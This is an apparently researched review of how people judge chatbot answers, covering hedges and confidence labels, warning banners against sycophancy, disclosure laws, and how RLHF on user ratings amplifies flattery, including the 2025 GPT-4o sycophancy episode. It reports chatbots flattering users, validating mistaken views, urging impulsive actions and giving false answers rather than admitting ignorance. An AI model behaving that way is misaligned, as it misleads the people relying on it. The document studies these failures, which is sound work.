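Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did more harm than good. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong moves than those who saw the description alone, but they also rejected many more right ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves fell from 21.5 points to 10.0. The groups had only about 42 people each, and participants judged recordings rather than playing the game. Still, the hedges had the same wording in both groups, so their placement probably caused the difference. The AI's uncertainty predicted its errors only slightly better than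 chance, with an AUC of about 0.55.

Hedges that models add unprompted are also a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who rejected only the hedged answers would miss about three-quarters of the errors. Hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

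Models rarely point out when they have guessed what a question means. In 471 cases where a question left out necessary context and the model answered anyway, it first stated its assumption or noted the gap in only 27. Stating the assumption might help users judge the answer, because they know what they meant to ask.

### How well can a model predict its own errors?

Confidence labels and hedges usually depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability, and highlights often do too. Even if that estimate is well calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, it may not help users choose which answers to check. For example, a chatbot that is right on half of all questions could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 50% confidence every time, but users couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

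Over a larger set of moves in the puzzle game, GPT-4.1 was right 53% of the time. The probabilities it assigned while choosing a piece averaged 97%, which was far too high. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its estimates for the chosen piece averaged 55%, which was much better calibrated. But the two measures separated right moves from wrong ones about equally well, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.65.

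Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what a model's reported confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, either in words or as a number from 0 to 100. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know", an option it had not been told about when it rated its confidence. Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted this choice with how well they predicted whether the answer was right.

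The main tests used Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models' reported confidence predicted correctness with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.68 (d′ of about 0.04 to 0.66). Their internal probabilities for the chosen answer did better, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 (d′ of about 0.43 to 1.19). Unaided readers had a d′ of about 0.3 to 1.3 in the experiments on made-up facts. The tasks were different, but reported confidence with a d′ near the bottom of its range would help most readers very little.

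Reported confidence was better at predicting whether the model would give the answer or withhold it. Kumaran measured this as

Δ = AUC for giving or withholding the answer − AUC for correctness.

The median Δ was 0.13 for confidence expressed in words and 0.20 for confidence expressed in numbers, but only about 0.02 for internal probabilities. Four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, showed the same pattern for reported confidence.

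A positive Δ doesn't by itself prove that reported confidence measures something other than correctness. A model might withhold answers whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, and confidence would then closely match withholding even if it were a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that overlapped with the internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, but predicted correctness little better than chance.

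So a score of "90% confident" may be a better indicator of whether the model would stick with its answer than of whether the answer is true. In one extreme case, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one set of questions. Internal probabilities would be a better basis for labels and highlights, but many commercial models don't make them available.

### Several answers that disagree

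Users can get around a model's poor estimate of its own reliability by asking the same question again and comparing the answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on two-choice questions and its errors are random. A user who treats any disagreement between two answers as a warning will catch 80% of wrong first answers and get false alarms on 20% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7.

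But models often repeat their mistakes. Suppose the chatbot is still right 80% of the time, but half of its errors come from questions it always gets wrong. Comparing two answers would then expose only 44% of the errors, because the repeated errors would look like confirmation.

No recent experiment seems to have measured how much seeing answers disagree helps lay readers judge them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by Si and colleagues, in which disagreement between answers was a useful sign of unreliability. Before their experiment with Theta, they also watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One complained that it didn't answer simple questions consistently and said, "I don't trust it as much." That participant lost trust in the chatbot as a whole, which may or may not help someone decide which of two answers is right.

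In Warren and colleagues' survey, comparing answers from several chatbots was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. An interface could show the answers together, but users would still have to read them all and work out which was right when they disagreed.

### Comparing the aids

The table brings together the effects of each aid. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so it doesn't rank the aids precisely.

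| Aid | Effect on discrimination | Effect on trust | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results beside the answer | Better, if the results are accurate | Slightly lower opinion of the AI | More to read |
| The user's own search | Better, if the results are accurate | Slightly lower opinion of the AI, but more trust in sound answers | A search for each answer |
| Links to sources | Better with good sources, though few people open them | Higher, even when the links are bad | About a minute more per question for those who open them |
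| Explanations | Little clear change, except when an explanation contradicts itself | Higher for right and wrong answers | A paragraph to read, and less urge to ask more |
| Confidence labels | None if unrelated to correctness, and probably small even if accurate | Higher or lower, depending on the label | Little time, but easy to misread |
| Highlights | Mixed, and limited by how well the tool finds errors | Lower in the largest experiment, higher in another | False alarms to check, and false comfort when the tool misses an error |
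| Hedged wording | Better on wrong answers only, worse when based on a poor estimate | Lower | Little time, but more right answers rejected |
| A precise statement of what the AI did | Better in the puzzle game | Lower for wrong moves, about the same for right ones | A few more words |
| Several answers | Probably better when errors vary, but not when they repeat | Lower when the answers disagree | Two or more answers to read and compare |

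## What helps against flattery and empty text?

Search results and links help with made-up facts because they bring in information from outside the answer. They help little when someone wonders whether a chatbot is just taking their side in a quarrel, because no web page shows what it would have told the other person. A simple alternative is to warn people that chatbots tend to agree with them.

Such a warning is meant to counter people's tendency to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Rathje and colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*, call this "blindness to sycophantic AI". Warnings should help if flattery works mainly because people don't see it as bias.

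### Warnings above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people. Participants had to have experienced a conflict very similar to one of four kinds, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which was told to treat their actions as reasonable and acceptable, as in the earlier live-chat experiment on quarrels.

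The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chat window with no banner or with one of three banners, which stayed on screen for the whole conversation. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner included a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The harm banner included the same warning and a statement that such agreement is bad for people's relationships and well-being.

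The table compares each banner with no banner, in standard deviations (d). A d of −0.18 means the average person who saw the banner scored at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw none. The ranges in the last two rows are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Basic | Sycophancy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
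| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | No clear change | No clear change | −0.14 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two explicit banners made people a little more critical of the chatbot. None of the three clearly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

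That doesn't prove that the banners had no effect on these two outcomes. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if its confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. The basic and harm banners met this standard for willingness to make amends, but the sycophancy banner did not, since it could have raised willingness by up to 0.17. The sycophancy banner could also have lowered feeling in the right by up to 0.19, and the harm banner by up to 0.20. The basic banner's interval for that outcome ends almost exactly at the limit.

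Even the most optimistic figure, 0.20 standard deviations, would be small compared with the effect of sycophancy itself. In the earlier live-chat experiment, people rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the critical one. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.20 would be 0.3 points, less than a third of that difference.

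The experiment also can't show whether the banners improved people's judgement of the chatbot, because everyone talked to the sycophantic version. People who saw the same banner above an honest chatbot might have trusted it less too. In signal detection terms, the banner would then have lowered the criterion without improving discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to show the banner to users of both kinds of chatbot and see whether trust fell more for the sycophantic one.

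### Inoculation against flattery

Political conversations seem to follow the same pattern. Marvel and Ju (2026) studied them in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels in that study didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused.

"Inoculation" comes from a theory the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. It holds that people can build resistance to persuasion by first meeting a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Researchers have since used the idea against misinformation, for example by showing people a misleading technique before they meet it in the news. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that the theory explains why experiencing an AI failure should teach people more than being told about one, but acknowledges that nobody had tested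 this for AI.

By that reasoning, a banner is weak inoculation because it only describes the failure. A video of an AI validating both sides of a stranger's quarrel would be stronger, but viewers would still only see it happen to someone else. A fuller version would have users describe one of their own quarrels to the AI, once from each side, and read both replies before asking for advice on anything important.

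### Why might warnings change trust but not judgement?

One possible reason is that the warnings barely changed what people thought of the chatbot. Suppose that seeing the chatbot as objective makes people feel more in the right, and that the two have a correlation of 0.3. Lowering perceived objectivity by 0.11 would then lower feeling in the right by only 0.11 × 0.3, or about 0.03, far too little for the banner experiment to detect. Weak warnings and a weak link between trust and persuasion may therefore be enough to explain the results.

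Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that warnings affect what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works partly through how it makes them feel. In their experiment, neither explicit banner made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. They also cite a 2010 marketing study, *Insincere flattery actually works*, as evidence that flattery can influence people who know it is insincere. This fits the earlier finding that a warm tone made a sycophantic chatbot seem less trustworthy but no less persuasive.

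The second is that readers may think a general warning doesn't apply to them. People often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. A banner warning that chatbots may agree with users who are wrong won't worry a user who is sure they're right.

The comparison with fact-checking labels supports this explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such labels have reduced how much people believe and share false content. A fact-checking label is attached to a particular claim, whereas a sycophancy banner appears above every answer and doesn't show which ones to doubt. The subject is different too, because a false news story usually isn't about the reader's own behaviour.

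The third explanation is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which makes them rely on it more. The evidence for this is weaker. In one of the two studies that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, Puppart and Aru's experiment with Estonian pupils, a lesson about ChatGPT made pupils reject more correct advice and had no clear effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. If warnings encouraged reliance, the banners should also have made people feel more in the right, but the estimates for all three leaned slightly the other way.

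In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, according to PsyPost, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain mainly by giving them one-sided facts, whereas validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the chatbots. A warning might therefore reduce some of the enjoyment without undoing the effect of the facts.

A calculation shows the difference between a verdict and the facts behind it. Suppose a user is 60% sure of being in the right, and an honest adviser would judge the quarrel correctly 90% of the time. The user thinks there is a probability s that the chatbot is a flatterer, which always agrees. If the chatbot agrees, the odds that the user is right rise by a factor of

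[s + 0.9(1 − s)] / [s + 0.1(1 − s)].

With s at 50%, the factor is about 1.7 and the user becomes 72% sure. If a warning raises s to 90%, the factor falls to about 1.1 and the user becomes only 62% sure. So someone who takes a strong warning seriously can discount nearly all of the chatbot's agreement.

But the chatbot also gives reasons. It might point out that the friend has cancelled plans before, which could be true and relevant whoever mentions it. The user may know that the chatbot has left out reasons on the friend's side, but the warning doesn't identify them. The user would have to think of them unaided, which people who feel wronged may find difficult.

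### Laws that rely on disclosure

Some legislators have turned to disclosure to reduce the harm that chatbots do, especially to minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's S9051, a bill to stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default repeat the notice at least every three hours during a long conversation.

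That notice is much like the basic banner, which had no clear effect on any measure. The participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the banner. In an earlier experiment, researchers attributed the same sycophantic reply to either a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust but hardly changed the reply's influence on people's view of the quarrel.

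These results are a reason to doubt that telling users "this is AI" will protect them from flattery. They don't show that the disclosure rules are useless, because the rules are also meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, which the experiment didn't test. Its participants were also adults who each had a single conversation, while the laws focus on minors who may talk to the same companion for months.

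### Supplying what the user can't see

A warning can alert users that something may be missing from an answer, but an interface could show them what it is. It could send the question a second time, as if the person on the other side were asking, and display the two replies together. Some suspicious users already check whether a chatbot's answers stay consistent, and the interface would do this for everybody.

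Klem and Peters' test suggests how much a user could learn from seeing the verdicts given to both people in a quarrel. Through its developer interface, DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both people that they were "not at fault" in 82.3% of pairs. So when that version clears a user, there is at least an 82.3% chance that it would clear the other person too. A user who saw it clear both people would learn that their own verdict meant very little.

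The second question is hard to write, though. The chatbot has only the user's account, so it would have to invent the other person's reasons to retell the quarrel from their side. Keeping the facts and changing only who is asking would be safer, but the second reply would still be affected by anything the user had left out.

None of the experiments above showed users the opposite reply to their own question. Showing it would counter the third-person effect, because the evidence would come from the user's own conversation. It would also supply some of the missing arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, conversations with more opposing arguments brought users' decisions closer together.

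However, opposing arguments aren't necessarily a fair sample of the evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people were about half as likely to find the number rule when the chatbot tried to contradict their guess as when it ignored the guess. For questions of fact, asking again without mentioning an opinion may be more useful than asking for opposing arguments.

Users could also show the conversation to someone who isn't involved. An outsider has no reason to defend the user's behaviour, but may still be misled if they read only the user's account and the chatbot's approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed people who imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel more than people discussing their own. This suggests that having no history with a quarrel isn't enough protection, although the two groups had different tasks and the first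 group was still playing the user's role, so the experiments didn't test true outsiders.

A second AI model could more easily serve as the outsider. It would read an account of the quarrel that names neither person and doesn't reveal which one is asking. The account would still be one-sided, but this should remove some of the bias towards the user, since Shapira and colleagues found that models gave more weight to a bare claim from the user than to one from a neutral third party.

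**Turning statements into questions.** Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask don't tell* that models were less sycophantic when they turned a user's statement into a question before answering. "I think boiled eggs keep for a month" would become "How long do boiled eggs keep?" In the notation of the opposite-view test, the model then answers from P(a | q) instead of P(a | q, v), so the user's view is less likely to affect the reply. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports that models were more sycophantic when users made firm statements or wrote in the first person.

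This was a test of models, not of whether users make better decisions. But users can try the method without new software and without having to recognise flattery. It should work best for questions of fact, because someone who asks "Was it wrong to leave after she insulted me?" is still telling the chatbot whose side to take.

**A chatbot that asks first.** Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could interview users about a conflict before giving an opinion. Questions such as "What did she say when you left?" could bring out facts the user hadn't thought to mention. Missing information was also a problem when people asked chatbots about medical symptoms. But a sycophantic chatbot could bias the interview by asking only about the other person's faults.

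The nearest experiments varied how much a chatbot agreed or argued, not whether it asked questions first. The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes one by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot challenged their thinking felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth than those whose chatbot validated them. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. These results suggest that people thought harder when challenged, but not that they made better decisions.

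*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. This neutral comparison is useful because the earlier experiments on quarrels lacked one. Two of the paper's studies added a chatbot that questioned users' views. Participants' ratings confirmed that the chatbots behaved as intended, so people could notice the differences, at least on average.

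### Changing the chatbot itself

Users benefit from a less sycophantic chatbot even if they don't notice the difference. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, novices fixed programs far better with the less sycophantic chatbot, although most never identified the other chatbot's sycophancy.

The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with three different sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to change its mind only for new evidence or a good reason. The two sycophantic versions were told to support the user, one gently and the other even at the expense of accuracy. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly argued for a different answer. Under this pressure, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified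 one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

These large differences had much smaller effects on users. In one study, 200 people talked with the chatbot about three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. The version they used didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, but users of the objective version were more likely than users of the unmodified one to become less confident. In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. People who got objective feedback added more to their drafts than those who got gently sycophantic feedback, but the final emails, graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't differ significantly in quality.

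Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more and could easily have missed smaller benefits. The tasks also gave sycophancy less chance to do harm. A complaint email can still be good after a little misplaced praise, but a program stays broken if the chatbot agrees with the wrong diagnosis.

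Users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the strongly sycophantic version significantly lower than the unmodified one, even though the sycophantic version was much less accurate under pressure. Many users might therefore switch off an honest mode if they could.

Developers could also alert users to sycophantic answers without changing the chatbot. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) argues for identifying harmful sycophancy as it occurs, because users are unlikely to notice it at the time. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers are sycophantic, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would raise 31 alerts, 24 of them correct. A permanent banner would appear above all 100 answers, including the 70 that aren't sycophantic. An alert might still fail to change the user's mind, as the banners may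 have, unless it also shows what the chatbot left out.

### Aids against empty text

To recognize an empty answer, readers need to compare it with what they wanted to know, because there may be no false statement to look up and no opposing side to consult.

Two experiments described earlier come close to testing an aid of this kind. In the puzzle game, readers judged the AI's moves much better when its messages included a few words on which piece it had chosen. When an answer was generic or incomplete, the French pupils who had attended a workshop asked for more about twice as often as other pupils. Both groups did better when they had something specific to judge or knew to ask for it.

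Summaries, lists of claims and side-by-side answers could do the same for ordinary chatbot replies. None of the experiments above tested whether these aids help lay readers recognise empty text.

If a 300-word answer can be summarized as "storage conditions matter", the reader can see how little it contained. But a model writing the summary could make a vague answer look definite. Belem and colleagues found that models often made claims sound more certain when paraphrasing them. A useful answer can also shrink a lot if it is padded, so readers would have to judge what remains, not how much the text shrank.

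**Lists of claims.** An interface could break an answer into separate statements and mark the ones that address the question. The reply that egg storage "depends on a number of factors" would produce a short list with no storage time in it. Counting the claims wouldn't work, because an irrelevant answer can contain plenty. For example, the runner who wanted a faster marathon time would get one claim about the heart and another about mood. A list could also make a confabulation more convincing, since "boiled eggs keep for three weeks" and "boiling seals the pores" look like solid information when separated from the surrounding prose.

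**Side-by-side answers.** Readers seem to notice padding and vagueness more easily when they can compare two answers, but Bharadwaj and colleagues designed their pairs so that one answer was clearly more concise or specific than the other. A chatbot that answers the same question twice might be vague both times, and their agreement could reassure the reader. The second answer would be more useful if the interface prompted the model to give a definite recommendation and what would change it. That would also encourage the model to invent a figure when it didn't have one, so this aid would work best alongside search results.

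A fair test of any of these aids needs a measure of how much an answer actually tells the reader. Researchers could list several possible answers to a question and ask people how likely each one is, before and after they read the chatbot's reply. If p is the probability that a reader gives to the true answer, the information gained is

log₂(p after / p before).

Suppose a reader starts with 25% on each of four storage times for boiled eggs, and the correct answer is one week. After reading "About a week", they put 85% on one week and 5% on each of the others, a gain of about 1.8 bits. "About three weeks" might leave only 5% on one week, a loss of about 2.3 bits. "It depends on a number of factors" would leave the probabilities unchanged, a gain of zero bits.

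The readers would also rate how useful each reply was. Someone who rates a reply as useful but gains nothing from it has probably failed to notice that it was empty. An aid that works should make this less common without lowering readers' ratings of informative replies. Readers who already know the answer will gain nothing from even the best reply, so researchers would have to choose questions that most participants can't answer.

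## What happens when models are trained on users' ratings?

Developers use people's ratings to test and train chatbots. If raters like an answer without noticing that it is false, flattering or empty, training can make similar answers more common. How serious this is depends on whether raters make the same mistakes.

### From a choice to a chatbot

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people choosing between two answers to the same question. Suppose a user thinks boiled eggs keep for a month, and raters see two replies. Reply A agrees, and reply B says they keep for about a week.

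Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that fits the raters' choices. They often use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]).

Turned round, it gives the difference in scores that a set of choices implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

If 55% of raters choose answer A over answer B, the difference between their reward scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The reward model learns from many such pairs, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

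In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot originally said "a month" 20% of the time and "a week" 80% of the time. With β at 1, it says "a month" 23% of the time after training. With β at 10 the figure is 65%, and with β at 20 it is 93%. A narrow preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot.

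Some developers skip this last round of training. Instead, their chatbot writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, however small its lead. This method is called best-of-N. If the egg chatbot writes eight answers, there is an 83% chance that at least one says "a month", and the user will then see an answer that says so.

Neither method can amplify an answer the chatbot never gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is already almost certain to give the same answer whatever the user believes.

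### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer with the same probability. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | Less than 0.1% |

Collecting more votes corrects raters' random mistakes if most raters tend to prefer the better answer, but it makes the wrong result more certain if most prefer the worse one. A reward model behaves similarly, because with enough data its scores come to reflect whatever most raters prefer.

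Average accuracy can hide the difference between random errors and shared ones. If raters are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception or a flattering answer misleads them, they are right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 raters would then be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, for a total of about 75%, and adding raters would not fix the second group. If raters were right 60% of the time on every question, the same vote would be right about 98% of the time.

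But shared bias doesn't always decide the outcome, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that the reward model's average preference for agreeing answers depends on the average of ln[P/(1 − P)] across pairs of answers, where P is the agreeing answer's share of the votes. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs but only 5% in a tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The average is about −0.11, so correcting answers score higher overall even though agreeing answers won nine of the ten pairs.

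Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If they share the belief, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest this but didn't test it. If they are right, ratings from a chatbot's own users are riskier than ratings from hired annotators, since users who press a thumbs-up button are nearly always rating replies to their own messages.

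### Do raters prefer agreement?

An early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, but also more likely to choose truthful ones. The researchers studied 15,000 choices between pairs of answers, from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

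The same researchers tested whether raters could resist a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored agreeing replies above corrections without explanations 95% of the time, though some of that gap probably reflects a preference for detail. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each one.

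Training on such scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During this training, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards arguments users said they liked and against those they disliked, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But some sycophancy was present before this training began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to choose among answers from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy became less common.

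A newer and larger audit suggests that raters prefer agreeable answers less strongly than many people assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were. The model had matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
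|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable, because agreeable answers often won when the user was right. But when the user had made an invalid moral claim, more agreeable answers' win rate still exceeded their loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they lost slightly more often than they won.

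Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that people generally reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF, so the new result narrows theirs rather than contradicting it. But the audit didn't train any chatbot on these choices. The egg example shows that training can turn a preference even smaller than 59% into a large change in behaviour, so a 59% preference may not be harmless.

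Tests of finished reward models also suggest mixed effects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Training on preferences may therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions but less honest on a large minority.

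### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o that users found sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

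A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

1.5w − 1(1 − w) = 2.5w − 1.

The honest answer scores higher as long as w, the weight on user ratings, is below 40%. Above 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, although neither signal has changed. A developer could raise w for some time without seeing any harm, until one more small increase takes it past 40%.

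Ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the chatbot, and the results were good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. A release test based on users' approval is unlikely to catch a fault that training on their approval produced, because both miss the same faults.

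The episode is strong evidence that ratings can mislead a developer, but it shows less clearly how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things in the same update, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a version of the update that left out the thumbs signal.

OpenAI also defends the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. I agree, because users are well placed to judge whether an explanation was clear, a recipe suited the cook or a reply addressed the question, and there is no answer key for such things. Sharma and colleagues report that raters reward truthfulness too. Discarding ratings would lose this information, so developers need to decide how much weight to give them and which other signals should limit them.

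### What users say they like

Experiments with more recent chatbots support the concern that users may give higher ratings to a less accurate chatbot. Naveed and Fain found that telling GPT-5.4-mini to be objective made it much more accurate under pressure. But people who discussed policy questions with the chatbot rated the objective version lower than the unmodified one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. These figures exclude the people who revised emails.

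The result doesn't show that people wanted wrong answers. The objective instructions changed both how often the chatbot agreed and how it sounded, so users may have disliked the way it expressed disagreement. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test of factual questions. The users discussed opinions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, so they had no chance to see that the objective version was more accurate.

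At the other extreme, users rated the strongly sycophantic version about as highly as the unmodified one. A developer relying on these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had no sign that the strongly sycophantic one was the least accurate.

People also tend to pick a sycophantic chatbot when they can choose. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 Americans described a personal situation and had short conversations about it with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported their views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. 54.6% of participants said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic version, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

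People who picked the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who picked the challenging version to say that it gave the most objective advice. This suggests that they weren't choosing it for better advice. A single click would have recorded all of these reasons as the same preference. If developers asked about understanding, usefulness and objectivity separately, they could decide how much each should count.

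Still, 45.4% chose one of the other versions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on practical decisions, people also rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful. But users trust sycophantic replies about their own quarrels more than critical ones, so ratings of personal advice may need more caution than ratings of tax help.

### Preferring a falsehood to "I don't know"

Raters may reward an answer even when they know it is made up. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 Americans pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know about. The instructions explained that one answer in each pair admitted not knowing and the other gave false information. People still preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices.

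In another experiment, both answers contained the same text, but one had its true statements bolded and underlined and its false ones crossed out in grey. People preferred the unmarked answer 60.1% of the time. Many commented that it looked neater, so the preference may reflect the look of the crossed-out text more than attitudes to truth.

Why people chose falsehoods is harder to explain. The same people rated accurate information as more important than information that might be wrong. Some may have skimmed the instructions or chosen the answer that looked more complete. They also had nothing at stake, because the researchers had supplied the questions. Someone who needed the answer might value an honest "I don't know" more. But paid raters usually have nothing at stake either, and a reward model would learn from their choices whatever the reason for them.

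### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

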